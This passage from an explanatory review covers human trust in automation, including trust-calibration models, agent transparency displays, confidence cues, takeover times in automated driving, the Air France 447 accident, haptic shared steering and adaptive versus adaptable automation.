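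In this version the order of successes and failures does not matter, because the tally is the same. This prediction seems to be wrong. As described earlier, people continued to trust a machine less if it had started out unreliable. In experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues that Schuler describes, people's use of an aid rose slowly when the aid improved but fell further when it got worse. A Bayesian model could account for some of this by giving recent results more weight, which is reasonable if the machine may have changed.

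Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, get effects of order from ordinary memory. Their model stores each use of an aid as the situation, the choice and the outcome. When it meets a new situation, it blends the outcomes of similar past uses, giving more weight to memories that are easier to recall. Apart from random noise, the strength of a memory is

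log Σ t^(−0.5)

where t is the time since each occurrence. An event nine time units ago adds a third as much to the sum as an event one unit ago, so recent and frequent experiences dominate.

The researchers compared the model with 16 people who searched aerial images for a target. On each trial, a person could choose an instant automated cue that was right 70% of the time or wait five seconds for a human commander's cue, which was always right. People later rated the automated cue as 74% to 82% reliable, depending on what information they had seen about its data, and the model's estimates were 77% to 81%. The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers had developed the model using data from these same people.

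The model also makes a prediction that it was not fitted to produce. Simulations added extra failures of the automated cue, either spread through a block of trials or concentrated in the first third. With only one piece of information about the cue's data, the model chose the commander in 40% of trials when the failures were spread out and 49% when they came early. Yet at the end of the block, it rated the automated cue about equally reliable in both cases. If people behave the same way, asking them how reliable a machine is will not reveal that they have stopped using it. This still needs to be tested in an experiment with people.

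### Different responses to good and bad performance

A different approach is to fit an equation directly to people's changing trust ratings. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, recruited 51 people to supervise a simulated group of robots searching for 30 survivors. Participants adjusted how widely the robots spread out, did subtractions in their spare time and reported changes in their trust in steps of 5 percentage points. The basic equation was

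new trust = A × old trust + B × performance + G

Performance was positive if the robots had recently found survivors faster than a standard based on the session so far, and negative if they had been slower. A determines how much of the old trust persists, B determines how strongly trust responds to performance, and G is a constant term. In an ordinary linear model, A, B and G are fixed. Williams and colleagues used a switched model, with one set of values for positive performance and another for negative, so trust could fall quickly and recover slowly, or fall slowly and recover quickly.

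They sorted participants into three groups by how trust persisted under good and bad performance. About 59% were "ambivalent", 33% "pessimistic" (quick to lose trust and slow to gain it) and 8% "optimistic". These shares correspond to 29, 16 and 4 people, a total of 49 instead of 51. In the ambivalent group, trust persisted about equally in both conditions, but B was nearly three times as large for bad performance as for good.

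The pessimistic group's values are harder to interpret. B was negative for both good and bad performance, so within each condition the equation predicts lower trust when the robots do better. People are unlikely to think this way, so the equation may reflect slow drifts in trust that had little to do with the survivors.

People who react strongly to each failure can still trust a good machine in the long run, because it succeeds much more often than it fails. In *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, Kalluri (2026) simulated people who lost more trust from a failure than they gained from a success, and found that their total losses could still be smaller than their total gains. But in the same simulation, trust was highest in the scenario with the least successful robot. The study had no human participants, so this result may reflect the simulation's assumptions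 more than how people behave.

Williams and colleagues fitted their equations to each participant's first full session and tested them by predicting trust in the second. The largest prediction error for any one person was smaller for each of the three group models than for a single model of everyone. For the pessimistic and optimistic groups, it was also smaller than for models fitted to individuals, perhaps because the individual models had been fitted to quirks of the first session. But if each group model was tested only on its own members, part of the group models' advantage would be expected, because the worst error among four people will usually be smaller than the worst among 51.

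They also did not fit an ordinary linear model to the same data, so the results show that people's trust changes in different ways, but not that modeling responses to good and bad performance separately makes the predictions more accurate.

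## What the machine shows and explains

An operator who judges a machine only by its results can't tell that something is wrong until it fails. A good display can warn her earlier by showing that conditions have changed or that the machine is using doubtful data. This can correct both her trust in the machine and her situation awareness. On the Royal Majesty, for example, a large "no satellite signal" message on the main console would have given the officers reason to doubt the GPS receiver and to find the ship's position another way.

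Transparency is how far a machine shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen.

### Three levels of transparency

Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida built a model of transparency on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, apply it to "agents", meaning robots and programs that choose actions with some independence. Each level covers a different kind of information:

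- **Level 1** shows the agent's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes.
- **Level 2** shows the reasons for those actions, including the constraints that shaped the plan.
- **Level 3** shows the predicted results, the chance of success and the uncertainty in these predictions.

Suppose a planning program recommends sending an unmanned boat to search a stretch of sea. At Level 1, the program would name the boat and the area. At Level 2, it might add that this boat is the fastest one with a suitable sensor. At Level 3, it might give an arrival time of 20 minutes and warn that fog could delay the boat.

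In Endsley's model, each level of awareness builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues treat their levels as separate kinds of information, and an operator may not need all of them. In an emergency, the operator may need only the proposed action and its likely result.

They also don't expect transparency to always increase trust. If a display shows that a machine is unreliable, trust should fall. A transparent display should therefore help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and researchers have to measure both.

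### Directing unmanned vehicles

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had people direct a mixed group of unmanned vehicles using displays based on the model. For each mission, a program recommended one plan and offered an alternative. Each participant did eight missions with each of three displays. In three of every eight missions, the recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions.

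*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the displays. The simplest showed only the plans. The second added reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart. The third also marked what was uncertain, using see-through symbols and notes such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed". The third display did not show predicted outcomes, so the experiment tested only part of level 3.

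Participants accepted correct recommendations about 76% of the time with the simplest display, 87% when they saw the reasons, and 89% when they also saw the uncertainty. The last two figures did not differ significantly. Overall performance and trust rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

The acceptance figures alone would prove little, because someone who accepted every recommendation would score 100% on this measure and still get three missions in eight wrong. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, describes better evidence from an experiment in which transparency increased both correct acceptances and correct rejections.

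The reasons probably helped in Mercado and colleagues' task because participants had information the program lacked. A participant who knew the commander's intentions could see from the reasons that the plan ignored those intentions. Reasons should help less when the operator has nothing to compare them with.

More information doesn't always help. Bhaskara reviews an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent recommended a new route for a convoy because of dense fog. A fuller display added that the fog report was an hour old. This seemed to create ambiguity, and people made no more correct decisions than when they saw only the reason. The report's age was relevant, but operators could not tell from it whether the fog was still there. In another study, showing reasons and predictions improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the display also included uncertainty.

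### Showing how confident the machine is

A confidence display shows how likely the machine's current answer is to be right. This can be more useful than showing the machine's average accuracy, because accuracy often varies from case to case. Suppose a pilot and a decision aid are each right 70% of the time. The aid is right 90% of the time in half the cases and 50% in the other half, while the pilot does equally well in both. If the display shows which cases are which, the pilot can follow the aid in the first half, decide for himself in the second, and be right 80% of the time overall.

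This gain depends on an accurate display. If the display shows 90% for every case and the pilot always follows the aid, he is right only 70% of the time. If it labels the two halves the wrong way round, he follows the aid where it is weak and ignores it where it is strong, and his accuracy falls to 60%. A wrong confidence figure can therefore be worse than none, especially for an operator who follows it carefully.

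McGuirl and Sarter tested a confidence display with pilots using a decision aid to deal with ice on their aircraft. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) reports that continually updated confidence information improved both trust calibration and the joint performance of pilot and aid.

Later evidence is less encouraging. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that transparency helped people managing unmanned vehicles use advice more accurately, but confidence information did not. This may be because a confidence figure indicates that a plan could be wrong but not which part to check.

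Designers can check a confidence display before any operator uses it, by testing whether about 90% of the answers marked "90%" are right. They should repeat the test when conditions change, because the figures may no longer be accurate. They also need to know how the figures affect what operators do. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) recommends confidence displays for AI systems but calls for systematic comparisons of their effects on observed reliance. In one of the six studies it reviewed, after an AI made errors, people's reliance on it fell less than their trust in it. A low confidence figure might likewise make people more doubtful without changing their behaviour enough.

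### A cue that responds to overtrust

A display that is always present is easy to stop noticing. Okamura and Yamada developed a method that responds only when a person's choices suggest overtrust. It has four steps:

1. The system estimates whether the person or the machine would do the task better under present conditions.
2. It records which one the person chooses. If she chooses the machine, it infers that she trusts the machine more than herself.
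3. If she would have done better by hand, it counts the choice as a possible case of overtrust.
4. If this choice and at least one of the previous two count as overtrust, it gives her a cue to reconsider.

They tested the method online with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could inspect a picture of the road themselves or leave the inspection to the drone. The drone was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after six checkpoints a storm began and its accuracy fell to 50%. Participants could hear thunder, and an indicator on the screen showed that the drone had become less reliable. Participants' accuracy when they inspected the pictures themselves did not fall, and averaged about 86% in the storm.

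One group received no cues, and each of the other groups received a different cue. The cue appeared just after an overtrusting choice, so it could influence only later choices. The written cue was "This choice might not be a good idea."

| Cue | Inspections by hand, good weather | Inspections by hand, storm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% |
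| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% |

Without a cue, people hardly changed their behaviour, even though the reliability indicator was in front of them. All four groups with cues inspected significantly more by hand in the storm than before it. But during the storm, only the group with the written message inspected significantly more by hand than the group without cues.

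That group was also better at telling roads with potholes from roads without them (d′ of 0.92, compared with 0.38). It gave correct answers at 72% of checkpoints, compared with 60% without a cue, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the five groups. The improvement is about as large as it would be if the message only changed who did the inspections. Inspections were 86% accurate by hand and 50% accurate by drone, so inspecting 22% of checkpoints by hand should give about 58% correct answers overall, and inspecting 63% by hand should give about 73%. The groups may have been too small to confirm the gain, because 78 of the 194 participants did not get far enough to be included, which left between 18 and 29 in each group.

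Some of the apparent overtrust may have been a response to the time limit. Okamura and Yamada estimate that inspecting all 22 checkpoints by hand would have taken 550 seconds, and participants had 510. They had time to do about 14 by hand, so they had reason to leave some checkpoints to the drone, but not to leave it nearly all of them. The researchers suggest accounting for such reasons by multiplying the person's accuracy by a factor for her willingness to do the task. If she wants to spend her time on something else and the factor is 0.5, her 86% accuracy counts as 43%, and using a drone that is right half the time would no longer count as overtrust.

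The experiment shows that a clear message can change what people do, but it doesn't show how much the timing matters. A fairer comparison would give another group the same message only once, when the storm began. The researchers also didn't ask participants how much they trusted the drone, so some may have obeyed the message without reconsidering their trust.

The method also requires the system to detect when the machine has become less accurate than the person. The researchers controlled the drone's accuracy in the simulation, but in real work, detecting this may be the hardest part. If the system can do it reliably, a designer should ask whether it would do better to hand the inspection over to the operator than to let her make a poor choice and then warn her.

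### Why explanations can make people accept wrong advice

An explanation gives the reasons for a particular piece of advice. It can help an operator find a mistake, but it can also make the mistake more convincing. If a program recommends the wrong boat because it is the fastest, the operator may confirm that it is the fastest and accept the plan without checking whether speed was what mattered. Reading the explanation may also take attention away from the original data.

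The invented figures below show why researchers need to measure acceptance of right and wrong advice separately. Each decision has two options, so rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer.

| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions if 80 of 100 recommendations are right | Correct decisions if 50 of 100 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 40% | 68 | 65 |
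| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 70% | 78 | 60 |
| Explanation that people can check | 90% | 20% | 88 | 85 |

The persuasive explanation improves decisions with the better machine, even though people accept many more of its mistakes, but it makes decisions worse if the machine becomes less accurate. A trial that used only the better machine and reported only overall accuracy would not reveal this danger.

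Experiments have found both effects. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* reports that transparency usually helps people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. But some studies found no benefit, and in others people used the advice less accurately because they became more inclined to agree with it. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people who saw more about how a system worked became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes. The experimenters suspected that information overload was the cause.

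*Agent Transparency for Intelligent Target Identification in the Maritime Domain* (Chan, 2017) reviews an experiment that compared several kinds of explanation. Telling people why an agent had acted as it did improved their understanding the most, and also increased their trust and their acceptance of its actions. The better understanding is a real benefit, but the higher acceptance is a benefit only if the actions were right, even though it is sometimes presented as a success in itself.

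*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) cites research suggesting that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify the answer. For example, if a program points to a shadow on a scan, a doctor can look at the shadow to check the program's answer. Being told that the program gave most weight to the patient's age would help her much less.

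### Judging before seeing the advice

Another way to guard against persuasive mistakes is to have the operator record her own answer before she sees the machine's. She has to look at the evidence first, and if the two answers differ, she has a reason to look again. The record also shows how often the advice corrected her mistakes and how often it led her to abandon a right answer.

Holland and colleagues used this order in their experiment with blue and orange squares. But everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment can't show whether answering first protects people from wrong advice. A test would need a second group that saw the advice first, and some wrong advice for both groups. Researchers should also count how often people reject correct advice, because people who have committed to an answer may defend it too strongly.

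### Asking people whether their trust is right

Displays and explanations are much harder to evaluate because people can't report how well calibrated their own trust is. Rehman's survey, published in October 2026, shows why. In May and June 2026, 342 people in South Korea each chose an AI system they had used and rated it on several scales. On the trust-calibration scale, they reported whether their trust matched the system's performance and whether they could judge when to trust it.

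People who trusted their system more were more likely to believe that their trust was well calibrated (a standardised coefficient of 0.63, where 1 would be a perfect relationship). Those who believed this reported relying on the system more (0.60). The survey didn't measure how well any of the systems performed, or record which kind of system each person had chosen, so it can't show whether anyone's trust was justified. Someone who greatly overtrusts a chatbot would probably still say that her trust matched its performance. Rehman acknowledges this, and notes that people who trust a system may just feel confident in their trust.

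The survey is more useful for learning what people think their trust is based on. Their trust was more closely related to how accurate they thought the system was (0.49) than to how well they thought they understood it (0.39). The statistical path from explanations through understanding, trust and perceived calibration to reliance was very weak (0.05). These results describe only how people's opinions were related at one time, so they can't show that better explanations would change anyone's behaviour.

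### The time it takes to judge a machine

Explanations, confidence figures and cues all take some of the time and attention that the machine was supposed to save. Suppose an operator handles 200 requests a day and needs two minutes to decide each one herself, or 400 minutes in all. Reading only a program's recommendations might take 10 seconds each, or 33 minutes a day. Reading the reasons as well might take 30 seconds each, or 100 minutes. If checking the reasons against the original data brings the total to 90 seconds each, she will spend 300 minutes and lose most of the benefit of the program.

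Mercado and colleagues found no increase in response time or workload. In a 2014 experiment by Helldin, as Chan describes it, people classified targets more accurately when they saw an agent's reasoning, but they took longer and had a higher workload. The display with reasoning contained much more information than the others, and participants thought that more training would have made them faster. Layout and practice may therefore explain part of the difference between the two experiments. Chen and colleagues expected extra information to increase workload, but suggested that a display could offset some of the increase by calculating figures for the operator, such as the chance of success.

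Operators may also be too busy at work to read a display that they would study carefully in an experiment. None of the 96 papers on trust calibration that Wischnewski and colleagues surveyed reported a field study, so it is hard to know how long people would keep reading explanations that nearly always supported good advice.

*Adaptable Automation Transparency* considers letting operators choose how much information they see. This would spare experts details they don't need, but an operator who trusts the machine too much has little reason to ask for more. Designers could instead base the amount on how much harm a mistake would cause. A hospital might show a one-line reason when a pump's software recommends a short pause, but require the nurse to look at the breathing record before she approves a higher dose.

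## Transferring and sharing control during the task

An operator who sees from a display that a machine is in trouble may take back the whole task, as a pilot does when he disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand. Researchers call this trading control, because only one party has control at a time. They call it sharing control when the operator and the machine act on the same thing at once. For example, a car may push the steering wheel gently towards the middle of the lane while the driver also turns it. Trading and sharing both happen during the task, whereas a designer settles a fixed division of tasks beforehand.

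An operator who suddenly receives control may not be ready for it. Sharing control continuously keeps her involved, but she and the machine may work against each other.

### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a driver is reading on her phone while her car drives itself along a motorway at SAE level 3, which allows her to look away from the road. The lane ahead is closed, and the car sounds a takeover request 7 seconds before it would reach the barrier. Those 7 seconds are her time budget. She has to go through six steps:

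1. She notices the request.
2. She looks up at the road.
3. She rebuilds her understanding of the situation, including where the other cars are and how fast they are going.
4. She chooses between braking and changing lanes.
5. She puts down the phone, gets her hands and feet to the controls, and acts.
6. She stabilises the car in its new lane or at its new speed.

The steps overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while she is still looking up. She can also skip a step. If she brakes hard for the barrier before finishing the third step, she may not know that a lorry is close behind her.

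### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of drivers resuming control. It measured take-over time from the request to take control, or from the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first intervention. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

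To find out what lengthens a takeover, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s longer |
| Using a handheld device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s longer |
| Other traffic on the road | 0.49 s longer |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no other task | 0.29 s longer |
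| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s shorter |
| Request instead of no request | 0.58 s shorter |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s shorter |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and audible requests each rest on five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect.

Takeover time depends partly on the time budget, so it isn't a pure measure of ability. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers with a budget of 3 seconds took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with 7 seconds took 3.04. Drivers given more time seem to use some of it, and another review found that their takeovers were also better. Fast responses in urgent experiments therefore don't show that 2 or 3 seconds' warning is enough.

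Averages also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. Suppose takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long tail of slow responses typical of reaction times. About one driver in fifty would then need more than 7 seconds, more than twice the average. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) gave the same warning about their own meta-analysis, and added that it measured how long takeovers took but not how well drivers performed them.

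The drivers in these experiments may also have been more prepared to take over than most drivers. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and a participant who comes to a laboratory to test an automated car probably expects something to happen. Participants were one second faster at their second takeover, which suggests that expectation matters a good deal. Someone whose car has driven without incident for six months is more like a participant at her first takeover, and may be even slower.

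Later reviews have not produced a standard time budget. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates alerts with much shorter takeover times and head-up displays with somewhat shorter ones. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles for *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They report that too short a budget makes the takeover unsafe and uncomfortable, while too long a budget lets the driver's alertness fall. They also found that earlier work had not systematically examined how much time is enough for different drivers and situations.

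### Why the hands return before understanding

Putting hands on the wheel is a practised movement that a driver can make while knowing almost nothing about the traffic. To understand the road, she has to look in several places, and watch some things for longer than a glance. Suppose she sees a car 40 metres behind her in the next lane. She can move over if it is travelling at her speed, but if it is going 10 metres a second faster, it will be beside her in 4 seconds. She can judge the distance at a glance, but she has to watch the car for a while to judge the difference in speed.

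Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured in the laboratory how long people need to take in a traffic scene. They showed 34 people animated scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the cars on a plan of the road and judge their relative speeds. People placed the cars more accurately the longer they had watched, up to about 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. The participants had nothing else to do, so a driver who also has to steer might need longer.

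Drivers take even longer to steady their steering after resuming control, around 35 to 40 seconds in a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014). Most experiments stop timing well before that, at the first press of a pedal or turn of the wheel.

How much understanding a driver has to rebuild depends on what she was doing before the request. In *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, de Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014) found that automation could improve drivers' awareness of the road if they were motivated or instructed to watch it, but reduced their awareness if they did something else, as drivers using automation often do.

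A sensor that detects hands on the wheel is therefore poor evidence that a driver is ready. A car that can predict where it will no longer be able to drive itself, such as at a motorway exit, could first prompt her to look up and only later to steer. That would give her time for the third step while the car is still driving safely.

### Mode confusion and automation surprise

A takeover is harder if the operator is mistaken about what the machine was doing. Many machines have modes, settings that change how they behave or what a command means. An operator makes a mode error when she does something that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The pilots at Mont Sainte-Odile made this error when they set their descent in the wrong units.

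Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied airline pilots who used highly automated cockpits. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), they argued that modes had become harder to follow because the machine could now change them itself, for example when the aircraft reached a certain altitude or approached a speed limit. Mode errors on older devices usually began with a wrong action by the operator, but on newer ones she could make an error by doing nothing, because she had not noticed a mode change she did not command.

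Sarter and Woods use the term "automation surprise" for cases in which a machine does something its operator did not expect. Surprises are most likely when a machine can do a lot without instruction and shows little of what it is doing. Suppose a car controls both speed and steering, and its steering function switches off when the lane markings disappear, while its speed function continues. The driver still feels the car following the traffic ahead, so she may believe it is also still steering.

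Training in how the modes work should reduce such errors, but it can't remove them, because a pilot may know what each mode does and still not notice which one is active. Designers can help by having fewer modes and by making mode changes conspicuous, especially those the machine makes by itself.

### Air France Flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The main official account is the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency. The captain had gone to rest a few minutes before the trouble began, leaving two copilots in the cockpit.

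Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust, because the measured speeds no longer agreed. The pilot flying said at once that he had the controls, which was an excellent takeover by the measure used in the driving experiments.

When he took over, the aircraft was in slight turbulence, close to the upper limit of the heights and speeds at which it could fly. The speed on the left-hand display had dropped from about 275 to 60 knots. The flight controls had also switched from "normal law", in which computers stop the pilot from raising the nose too far, to "alternate law", which lacked that protection. The computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed, but no message made this clear.

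Within 11 seconds the other pilot said they had lost the airspeed readings and were in alternate law. Neither pilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure, which would have told them to set a suitable pitch and thrust. The pilot flying had already begun to raise the nose, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The other pilot told him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

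At 2:10:51 a stall warning began to sound continuously. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle (the angle of attack) to produce enough lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up. About 15 seconds later, the three airspeed displays agreed again. The original fault had lasted about a minute, but the crew now faced a much worse problem, a stall that the fault itself had not caused.

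The stall warning lasted 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. BEA offers several possible reasons. Another alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the stall warning. The stall warning had already sounded briefly when the autopilot disconnected, so the pilots may have thought it was false. The pilot flying may have believed they were going too fast, since he later said so and tried to extend the speed brakes. No instrument showed the angle of attack.

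Mode confusion probably contributed too. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the aircraft, disappeared and returned several times. It came back four seconds before the continuous stall warning began, in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot announced the mode. The BEA thinks the pilot flying was probably following the bars, perhaps believing they would keep the aircraft at its cruising height.

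When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at around 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped, because the system treated the angle of attack as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots. Shortly afterwards the pilot flying pushed the nose down, which was correct. The speeds became valid again and the warning came back, so pushing the nose down seemed to make things worse. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28.

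BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling. It listed the pilots' control inputs and missed diagnoses among the causes, but attributed them to surprise, unclear displays and lack of training. Neither copilot had practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. BEA also criticised the procedures' assumption that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and look up the remedy. In this case the pilots failed to control the flight path, which made the situation harder to understand, and their confusion made the aircraft harder to control.

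BEA is more certain about what the pilots did than about why. The flight recorder did not store the speed or the flight director bars shown on the right-hand display, which the pilot flying was using, and BEA presents its explanations of his thinking as possibilities. The failures of display and training don't depend on those explanations. More hours of watching the autopilot would not have prepared him, since he needed practice in the specific situation in which it disconnects.

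### Sharing a steering wheel

A driver who always keeps her hands on the wheel doesn't need to take it back from the car. David Abbink, Mark Mulder and colleagues developed this idea as haptic shared control, in which the machine communicates with the operator through forces on a wheel or stick. The driver feels what the car is about to do, and the car responds to her actions.

In its simplest form, the machine's turning force on the wheel is

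torque = K × (θ(machine) − θ(wheel))

Here θ(machine) is the steering angle that would keep the car on the machine's intended path, θ(wheel) is the actual angle, and K is the stiffness of the machine's control. If K is 0.2 newton-metres per degree and the driver holds the wheel 10 degrees away from the machine's angle, she feels a torque of 2 newton-metres. She is driving by hand if K is zero, but if K is very large she can't move the wheel away from the machine's angle, so the machine is steering.

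The driver's arms also behave roughly like a spring. If she wants the angle θ(driver) and holds the wheel with stiffness D, it settles where the two torques balance:

θ(wheel) = [K × θ(machine) + D × θ(driver)] / (K + D)

Suppose the machine steers toward 10 degrees while the operator steers straight ahead. With K at 0.2 and D at 0.3, the wheel settles at 4 degrees. If she tenses her arms and raises D to 0.8, it settles at 2 degrees. This gives her more control, and she doesn't have to find a switch or remember a mode.

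Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested shared control of steering with 42 drivers on curves in a simulator. Compared with manual driving, shared control reduced the largest sideways error by 11% and steering reversals by 16%. Full automation reduced the largest error by 35%. Shared control was therefore less accurate than full automation, but it kept the driver involved. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the automation fails.

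The machine's forces are a nuisance when they push the car away from the path the driver wants. A driver who cuts a corner slightly, as many do, has to push against a machine that steers towards the middle of the lane. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) compared continuous guidance with guidance that acted only when the car strayed more than half a metre from the centre. All the versions prevented large errors. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, and drivers preferred its ordinary version to the simplest half-metre version. However, the varying forces drivers applied suggested that they were sometimes fighting the continuous guidance.

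Near the end of each drive, the experimenters switched the guidance off without warning. Drivers who had received continuous guidance then steered worse for a short time, while those with the half-metre margin did not. The first group had apparently adapted to the extra force, a small version of the out-of-the-loop problem. A single drive can't show what would happen after a year of using the guidance.

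In some conflicts, it is too dangerous to let the driver overpower the car. Itoh and Inagaki (2014) studied drivers who began to change lanes when another car was in the way. One system made the wheel harder to turn, and the other overrode the driver and steered. The overriding system was better at preventing collisions, but drivers were more willing to accept the stiffer wheel. The choice should depend partly on how reliably the car detects other vehicles, because when the car intervenes by mistake, a driver can overcome a stiff wheel more easily than a takeover.

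### The feeling of being in control

The sense of agency is a person's experience of controlling her own actions and, through them, events in the world. Researchers suspect that operators who lose this sense also fall out of the loop. In a flight simulator, Berberian and colleagues automated more and more of the steps needed to avoid another aircraft. First the machine chose the heading, then it also entered the heading, and finally it did everything. Participants felt less in control at each stage.

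*Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* (Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada, 2021) reports a different pattern when people and machines acted together. In each of two experiments, 30 participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. They were not told that the computer reduced their errors by a set percentage. At 90% automation, for example, a joystick position that would have put the cursor 100 pixels off target put it only 10 pixels off.

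Ueda and colleagues found that participants felt more in control with some automated help than with none. This feeling began to decline only above 90% automation, and with full automation it was weaker than with no help. They suggest that a small contribution from the operator may be enough to maintain the operator's sense of agency while keeping nearly all the benefit of automation.

The two results are compatible. Berberian's participants lost control of whole steps of the task, including the decision, while Ueda's kept moving the joystick and saw the cursor go roughly where they intended. People seem to feel responsible for a result if it matches what they were trying to do.

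The finding also suggests a danger that a person whose errors the computer has cut by 90% may feel she is doing well but be unable to do the task alone. Ueda and colleagues did not test this by switching the help off. The sense of agency may keep an operator engaged, but a designer shouldn't treat it as evidence that she could take over.

### When the machine changes the allocation

In adaptive automation, the machine decides during the work when to take over part of a task and when to give it back. It needs a trigger, and researchers have tried four main kinds:

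- **Events.** The machine changes the allocation when something specified happens, such as an engine fire. This is easy to predict, but the operator may get help that she doesn't need.
- **Performance.** The machine steps in when the operator's results get worse. It responds to real difficulty, but only after she has begun to fail.
- **Physiological state.** The machine estimates workload from signals such as heart rate or brain activity. It may notice strain before mistakes appear, but such signals are noisy and differ between people.
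- **A model.** The machine predicts workload from the tasks in hand, such as the number of aircraft a controller is handling. It can act in advance, but only as well as the model predicts.

A trigger that responds to the operator can also make the machine switch repeatedly between giving and withdrawing help. If help reduces her workload, the machine may withdraw it, which raises her workload again. A designer can prevent this by using two thresholds, for example giving help when estimated workload rises above 80 and withdrawing it only when workload falls below 50.

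To show that a trigger works, researchers have to separate the benefit of well-timed help from the benefit of any help at all. Prinzel, Freeman and colleagues (2003) did this with a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control. They calculated an index of engagement from each person's brain waves by dividing the power in the fast beta band by the combined power in the slower alpha and theta bands. For one group, the task switched to manual control when the index fell and to automatic control when it rose.

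Each person in a second group received the same switches at the same moments as a partner in the first group, regardless of their own brain activity. A third group received switches in a random pattern. The first group, whose own brain activity controlled the switching, tracked better and had lower workload than the other two. This is good evidence that timing mattered, because the second group had exactly the same amount of help as the first. However, the result comes from one laboratory task, and engagement isn't the same as workload.

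Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared changing the allocation of control during a task with fixed automation or manual control. When allocation changed, workload was lower by about 0.50 standard deviations, task performance was better by 0.35, and handling of failures and related safety measures improved by 0.30. Triggers based on the operator's state had the largest benefits, followed by triggers based on events. Triggers based on performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and in some experiments they increased fatigue and anxiety. Operators may feel that the machine is correcting them if they know it will step in when they make a mistake.

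These figures are rough. The confidence intervals for workload, performance and safety all have the same width, which suggests heavy rounding. The analysis also mixed comparisons with manual control and comparisons with a fixed allocation, so a benefit doesn't show that changing the allocation is better than a well-chosen fixed one. Some of the systems it included let the operator make the changes, so it doesn't show whether the operator or the machine should make them.

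### When the operator changes the allocation

Researchers call automation adaptable, as opposed to adaptive, when the person decides what the machine does and when. An ordinary autopilot is adaptable. The operator knows about each change because she made it, so adaptable automation should cause fewer surprises. According to Johnson, experiments by Sauer and colleagues found that under high stress, people with adaptable automation worked more actively and were more confident than those with adaptive automation. Under low stress, neither clearly improved performance on the main task.

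The disadvantage is that deciding adds to the operator's work. Suppose she needs 20 seconds to hand over part of a task and check that the machine has understood. In a quiet period, she can easily spare that time to save five minutes later. In an emergency, help would be far more useful, but she may not have 20 seconds to arrange it.

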